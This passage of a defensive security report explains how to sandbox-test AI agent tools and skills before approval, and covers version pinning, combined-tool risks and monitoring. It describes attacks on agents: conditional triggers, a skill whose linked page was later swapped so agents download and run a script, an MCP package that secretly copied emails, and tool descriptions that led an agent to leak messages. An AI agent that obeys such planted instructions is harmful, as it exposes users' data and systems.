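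Changing the clock can also break encrypted connections. If the sandbox's date is in 2028, most of today's website certificates will have expired, and the tool may stop simply because it can't connect. A sinkhole or proxy that issues its own certificates can avoid this. Some programs get the time from an outside server instead of the local clock, so the tester has to change the server's response too. Others measure how long the machine has been running, which a new date doesn't affect.

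Programs that wait by sleeping need a different method. The sandbox intercepts the sleep request, returns immediately and moves the clock forward, so that the time is what it would have been after a real sleep. Four of the 32 sandboxes that Küchler and colleagues tested shortened sleeps. In their collection, 3.1% of malicious samples slept for more than three minutes and 2.3% for more than ten, so a short run without this feature would have missed what those samples did after waking.

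Skipping sleep calls doesn't help if the program waits in some other way or hands the job to the system's scheduler and exits. It can also disrupt harmless tools. A server that normally pauses between attempts to reach a busy service will send all its requests in a burst, which may look like an attack or get it blocked. It makes sense to run the tool at normal speed first and skip sleep calls only in a second run, so that the tester can tell which oddities the sandbox caused.

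### Realistic data and several environments

If a tool looks for something worth stealing, the sandbox should contain a convincing imitation of it. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 academic papers that used malware sandboxes and developed guidelines from them. They recommend an environment with signs of normal use, such as documents, pictures and browser activity. For an agent tool, the equivalent would be a code repository with a commit history, a shell history, cloud settings with fake keys and an agent that already has other tools installed.

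The researchers then ran 1,471 malware samples in two sandboxes, one that followed their guidelines and one that did not. The first recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much activity as the second. The guidelines also cover the recording method and other settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the user files. Missing components and evasive malware were still common problems in the first sandbox.

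Realistic test data take time to prepare and maintain, and one wrong detail can hide a program's behaviour. Moser and colleagues analysed a worm, Plexus.B, that ran its payload only if its file name contained a certain string. The sample had a different name in their system, so an ordinary run would have missed the payload. A tester should install an agent tool under its published name in its usual folder, and start it with the documented command.

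No single environment will satisfy every condition. Moser and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that testers could vary the operating system, installed programs and date, but that maintaining so many machines is expensive and most changes have no effect on any given sample. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no conditions to 1,024 with ten.

Testing a few complete profiles that resemble the places where the tool will run is better than changing one condition at a time, which takes less effort but fails against a skill like Stealth Ops that needs three conditions at once. For many organisations, these profiles would be a developer's laptop, a CI job and a production server at night. The server profile could meet all three of Stealth Ops's conditions, and the CI profile would have triggered the second stage of SANDWORM_MODE without delay.

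### Comparing environments

The tester can also compare runs from different environments. If a tool contacts five addresses on the imitation laptop and two in an obvious sandbox, the tester can investigate the difference, even if none of the addresses looks suspicious. Researchers have used this method to find malware that checks its surroundings. It can also expose decoy behaviour like Andromeda's, because the decoy appears in only one of the records.

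Runs can differ for harmless reasons. A server may print less when it runs in CI, and an agent's choices vary from run to run. The tester therefore needs several runs in each environment. For an MCP server, a driver that sends identical calls removes much of the variation. A skill's runs still depend on the agent's choices, so small differences between them are weak evidence of conditional behaviour.

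Comparing two environments will not expose a tool that checks for a recorder if both run the same visible one, because the tool will behave the same way in both. At least one environment should therefore have its recorder outside the virtual machine.

### Forcing the branches that a run did not take

Moser and colleagues tried to avoid guessing the right conditions altogether. Their 2007 system ran Windows malware in an emulator and forced it down paths that it would not have taken by itself. For the Blaster worm, run on 1 January, the method works as follows:

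1. The program asks the operating system for the date, and the emulator labels the answer so that it can follow the value through memory.
2. The program compares the day with 15. Because the comparison uses a labelled value, the emulator saves a snapshot of the process.
3. The program continues as it normally would. The day is 1, so it does not attack.
4. When the program is about to exit, the emulator restores the snapshot, changes the day to a number above 15 and updates every other value that depends on it.
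5. The program now compares the month with August. The emulator repeats the procedure, and the attack code runs.

The report lists the attack and the dates that trigger it. The same method can recover a bot's command words, because the bot has to compare each incoming message with them.

The researchers tested 308 malware samples, of which 172 made at least one decision based on input that the system tracked, such as the date, a file or a network message. Exploring the branches not taken increased the amount of code analysed by more than 10% in 151 samples, and more than tripled it in 43.

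Exploring every path through a program can take too long. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has over a million paths, and running them all could take eight months at the system's limit of 20 seconds per path. Moser and colleagues stopped each analysis after 100 seconds, when 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths. An attacker can add decisions to make this worse, or use calculations that the emulator can't reverse. Forced paths may also crash the program or show behaviour that could never occur in real use. Fourteen years later, Küchler and colleagues still considered such techniques too slow for malware analysis services.

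For many agent tools, a tester can expose some delayed or conditional behaviour by hand. MCP servers in Python or JavaScript often come with readable source, so the tester can search for code that checks the date, the host name, the environment or a stored counter, then change the condition in a copy of the tool and run that copy in the sandbox. If the newly exposed code sends a fake key to an unknown server, the tester has enough evidence to reject the tool. If it tries to fetch instructions from a server that no longer answers, the tester learns only that the tool can receive instructions, which may be reason enough to reject it.

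An emulator cannot force the branches in a skill's written instructions, because the agent decides whether a condition applies. The tester can instead list each "if" and "when" in the text and write a request that satisfies it. For the skill with the password instruction, that means asking the agent to remove a fake password and checking whether the link appears.

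## What changes after the test, and how to tie approval to what was tested

Even if a tester finds every hidden trigger in a tool, the tool could still become harmful after approval, because both it and its surroundings keep changing.

| Change after the test | Do the tool's approved files change? | How to catch or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The author releases a new version | Yes | Allow only the tested version |
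| A dependency releases a new version | No | Fix the version of every dependency too |
| Someone edits a web page that the skill tells the agent to read | No | Keep a copy of the page and block the original |
| The operator of a remote server replaces its code | No | Compare its function list and replies over time |
| The user gives the agent another tool | No | Test the tools together |

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval.

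### An update that copied every email

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message. A tester could have examined 1.0.15 thoroughly and been right to approve it, but that approval would have given no assurance about 1.0.16.

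Other sources support the main facts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version's release to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a malware record published on 26 September with information from Google's open-source security team, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Postmark says the package impersonated the company, which had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. Anyone who asked Postmark about the package before testing it could have learned that it was not official.

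The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before npm stopped offering the package. One organisation may download a package many times, so neither download figure is a count of victims.

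When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. The package stayed on the machines that already had it, and the deletion made the versions harder to compare for anyone who hadn't kept a copy.

As with the malicious Email Skill, rerunning the test on version 1.0.16 would probably have exposed the change only if the tester recorded each message's recipients, not just the hosts contacted.

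### A link whose content changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR described an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub skill collection with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

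The skill told the agent to install a "Stitch SDK" by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai, a domain owned by AIR, not Google. The skill itself contained no setup instructions. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

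AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of all of them. Nobody else has confirmed these claims. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the 26,000 figure to AIR. The firm counted agents by the addresses they sent back, and The Hacker News doesn't report whether AIR removed duplicates. AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills.

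The method is better established. The Hacker News notes that the scanners examine only the submitted files and that real attackers had used it for months. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by the skills.sh marketplace. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that outside content can change after someone has vetted a skill.

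An observed run before the switch would have recorded a visit to stitch-design.ai and, probably, a harmless installation. A careful tester might have noticed that Google's tool is at a different address, but nothing in the agent's behaviour would have been malicious. Pinning the skill's version would not have helped, because its files never changed. The tester has to save the linked page, put the copy in the approved skill, change the instruction to use it and block the original address. If the page leads to further downloads, the tester has to do the same for those.

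### Tools that are dangerous together

Two functions can each pass a test and still be unsafe together. *Agent Smith in Action* gives the example of a server with one function that runs shell commands and another that writes files. The first rejects any command containing a forbidden word such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can use the second to write a script containing "rm", then use the first to run it. The check allows this because the command that runs the script doesn't contain the forbidden word.

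The paper's system, SCAN-MCP, looks for such chains by working out from the source code what each function reads, writes and executes. A language model then judges whether the output or side effect of one function could feed another. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws across 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of the reports (31%) involved a chain of functions.

Most of these reports are unconfirmed. The researchers checked 150 by hand and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. When they ran only the final function of each confirmed chain, the harmful effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases, which is good evidence that the danger came from combining the functions. This is weaker evidence about the other 8,402 chain reports, because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. None of the 20 chain reports they checked came from servers with 50 or more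 functions, which produced almost a third of all chain reports.

In one confirmed attack chain, an agent using a popular browser-automation server opened an attacker's website, clicked its file-selection button and uploaded a password file from the user's machine. The server's developers at first considered the report outside their security scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handles file uploads.

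SCAN-MCP covers only chains within one server. The NSA describes a demonstration in which the same agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's function descriptions led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. Testing that server alone could have revealed the new description but not the theft, because there would have been no messages to steal.

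Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since an agent with 50 functions has 2,450 ordered pairs. A tester can concentrate on pairs where one function brings in outside text or writes a file and the other runs programs, reads private data or sends something out. The approval should name the other tools present during the test, and adding a high-risk tool should prompt a new test.

An attacker can also split harmful behaviour across several skills, or get the agent to write it into a skill during use, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026).

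### From the record to a decision

Suppose an accounts department wants an MCP server that reads PDF invoices and enters the totals in an online ledger. The tester runs it with a test ledger account, fake credentials, and both ordinary and hostile invoices, then looks for an explanation of each recorded event.

| Recorded event | Explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to api.ledger.example after an invoice is entered | Documented; sends the supplier and total | Allow, with an access key that can only add entries |
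| The server starts pdftotext | Documented; extracts text from the PDF | Allow |
| Reads from the invoice folder | Needed for the task | Allow reading only |
| Writes to a temporary folder | Needed for the conversion | Allow in a scratch folder |
| Connection to crash.vendor.example after a damaged PDF | Documented crash report; includes the supplier's name | Deny; the server works without it |
| A shell runs "git --version" at startup | A library's version check | Deny; the server works without it |
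| Search for cloud credentials at startup | A library for a storage feature the department doesn't use | Deny; the server works without it |

The first four events fit the tool's purpose. The other three have plausible explanations, but the department doesn't need those events to happen, so the tester approves the server with restrictions. If only the first four had occurred, the tester could have approved the server as it was and still used them as limits.

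Some results would justify rejecting the server even if it did everything else well. If the crash report had contained the planted cloud key, the server would be either stealing credentials or handling them badly enough to be rejected anyway. If a hostile file name had started a program, the tester would report the bug to the maintainer and reject this version. If the ledger had never accepted an entry, the result would be inconclusive, because the server's main function would be untested.

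The tester can then write the approval as a short set of rules:

```
tool          invoice-reader 2.4.1
files         SHA-256 hash of the tested package
dependencies  exact versions, with a hash for each
network       api.ledger.example, port 443; nothing else
programs      node, pdftotext; nothing else
read          invoice folder, the server's own files
write         scratch folder
functions     read_invoice, enter_total
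not tested    delete_entry (blocked)
tested with   the department's current agent and model, no other tools
```

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, proposes a similar format for skills in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). The format lists permitted domains and denies all others, names exact file paths and states whether the skill may use a shell. The skill's author writes this list, so an organisation still has to check it against an observed run and enforce it.

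Enforcement works best outside the agent. NVIDIA notes that an agent application can inspect a command before it starts but can't control what the process does once it is running, whereas operating-system rules cover every process in the sandbox. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific web addresses and access methods. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it could let the invoice server add ledger entries but block its requests to download the whole ledger. NVIDIA also advises sending DNS lookups only to trusted resolvers.

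Before anyone uses the tool, the tester should run the same tasks again with the rules in force, because a denied program may turn out to be necessary.

### Fixing the version by its hash

A hash of a tool's files is a more reliable record of what was tested than a version number, because the hash changes if any byte of the files changes. Before starting the tool, the organisation's software can recalculate the hash and refuse to run the tool if it doesn't match the tested one. If the start command doesn't include a version, as in "npx postmark-mcp", it may download whatever version is current in the registry.

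OWASP also recommends pinning every dependency by hash, including indirect ones. A requirement such as "requests>=2.25.0" accepts any later release, so the same tool installed on two different days may run different code. Keeping the tested package and its dependencies in an internal registry avoids this and preserves a copy if the author deletes the original.

For skills, the approved folder should be read-only. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of their self-modifying attack to zero without interfering with harmless skills. A read-only folder doesn't stop an agent from obeying a harmful instruction that was already in it when it was approved.

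The user of a remote server cannot fix its version. The user can save the server's function list and descriptions, compare them with the current ones at each connection, and suspend the approval if they differ. The operator can still change how the server handles data without changing a description, so it makes sense to send the server only data that the organisation would entrust to the operator.

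Pinning a version also preserves its bugs. Anyone who kept an old release of Anthropic's Filesystem server would still have had both path flaws that later versions repaired. The NSA therefore recommends an inventory of every deployed server, with its version, patch history and known security problems, so that someone can find the affected machines when a flaw becomes public.

### Repeating the run on each update

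An update should go through the same test as the original, and most of the work can be automatic. The tester runs the approved version and the new one on the same day, from the same clean image and with the same calls, and compares:

- the function list, descriptions and arguments
- destinations, including accounts and recipients
- programs started, with their command lines
- files read, written or left behind

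Running both versions on the same day keeps changes in the package manager's or agent's own traffic out of the comparison.

For postmark-mcp, this comparison would show one extra recipient. Comparing the source code would show one extra line, which is probably faster to notice. Both comparisons are useful, because a large update may change thousands of lines but add only one destination.

A new feature usually needs new permissions, so a difference is a reason to ask questions rather than reject the update. Even when there are no differences, the old test calls may never reach the new code, so the tester should read the release notes and add calls for any new function.

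Waiting before adopting an update gives other people time to find problems. The OSV record for postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the malicious release, so an organisation that routinely waited two weeks would have avoided that release. Waiting also delays security fixes, so an update that repairs a known flaw should go straight to testing.

### What one run gets wrong

Automatically generating rules that allow everything that happened during the run and block the rest leads to two kinds of mistake.

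The first is blocking legitimate functions that the run didn't reach. Of the 19 repositories in the SandScope study that declared network use, 14 showed none when run. An automatic allow-list would have given those 14 no network access, and any function that needed it would have failed. Rarely used functions are the most likely to be blocked. For example, a backup tool may contact its storage service every night but run its recovery program only after a disk fails, so the allow-list could block that program just when it is needed.

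The second mistake is allowing something harmful that looked normal. Testing AIR's skill before the switch would have put stitch-design.ai on the allow-list, which would have permitted the later attack page. Testing the skill Flow Nexus would likewise put the "analytics" address to which it sent credentials on the list. Permission to contact a shared service such as GitHub also covers every account on it, including the attacker's.

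Someone has to justify each destination before it goes on the list of those the tool may contact. Running the tool several times with different tasks reduces the risk of leaving out a destination it needs, as does adding destinations from the documentation after checking who owns them. Neither step does much to prevent the tester from allowing a destination the tool shouldn't contact. To avoid that, the tester needs to know what data the tool sends and who receives it.

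Users will sometimes need an exception. NVIDIA recommends asking for approval each time and never saving the answer, because a saved approval for a legitimate edit to a startup file could later let an attacker edit the same file. It also warns that people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. To reduce the number of requests, a permission that staff need every day should be tested again and added to the list.

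### Monitoring after approval

Continued monitoring can catch behaviour that starts after the test. When AIR changed its page, an agent that had followed ordinary documentation would have started downloading and running a new script. A monitor with a list of the approved programs and destinations could have reported the script, even though the skill's files had not changed. Monitoring also covers real inputs and months of use, which no test can reproduce.

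The rules should block what they can, because an alert may arrive after the data has been sent. A monitor that recorded the extra recipient in postmark-mcp would have reported the first stolen email without preventing the theft.

The NSA recommends logging every function call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Such a log would help investigators work out which emails were copied. It would also contain the text of those emails, including any passwords, so it would be worth stealing and would need access limits and a deletion date.

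Staff time is probably the largest burden. If 50 people each have an agent that makes 200 calls a day, and one call in a thousand raises a false alarm, someone has to review ten false alarms a day. An alert for any departure from a short approved list is easier to investigate than a general suspicion score, because the reviewer knows which rule the tool broke. AgentSpy's small experiment found no significant slowdown from recording, so processing time may matter less.

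### What official guidance and registries ask for

Six agencies from five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The law firm Reed Smith says its advice includes testing in a separate environment before deployment and keeping a list of trusted third-party tools. TechInformed also lists readable logs of tool use and a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components.

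The NSA's own MCP guidance, published the same month, recommends that organisations with a code-audit process apply the strictest form of that process to MCP servers. Its sandboxing advice is mainly about tools in daily use. It says that servers should have no access to files or internal networks they don't need, and that operating-system controls should confine each tool. These are recommendations, and each organisation still has to decide what counts as a sufficient test.

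OWASP comes closest to recommending that skills be run under observation. Version 0.5 of its list, from June 2026, advises organisations to run skills in isolated sandboxes and compare what they do with what they declare. It also recommends that companies have a person approve every update, and that installed skills be scanned repeatedly. Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers reviewed the list, says version 1.0 was published on 17 August.

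The sample code in version 0.5 is much weaker than the advice. It runs a skill's script for up to 30 seconds in a container with no network and returns only the printed output and exit status. It would not record which processes the script started or what address it tried to reach.

The ClawHub registry has tightened its publishing process. OWASP reports that during a malware campaign in January 2026, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, and ClawHub ran no automatic scan. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind ClawHub, report that the registry now runs three scanners and an automated review before publication. It also produces a "skill card" documenting each skill.

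None of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs, so passing them is not the same as an observed run. The plan also includes cryptographic signatures, which the registry had not introduced when the paper was written. A signature would let users check who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it since, but a publisher could still sign a harmful update.
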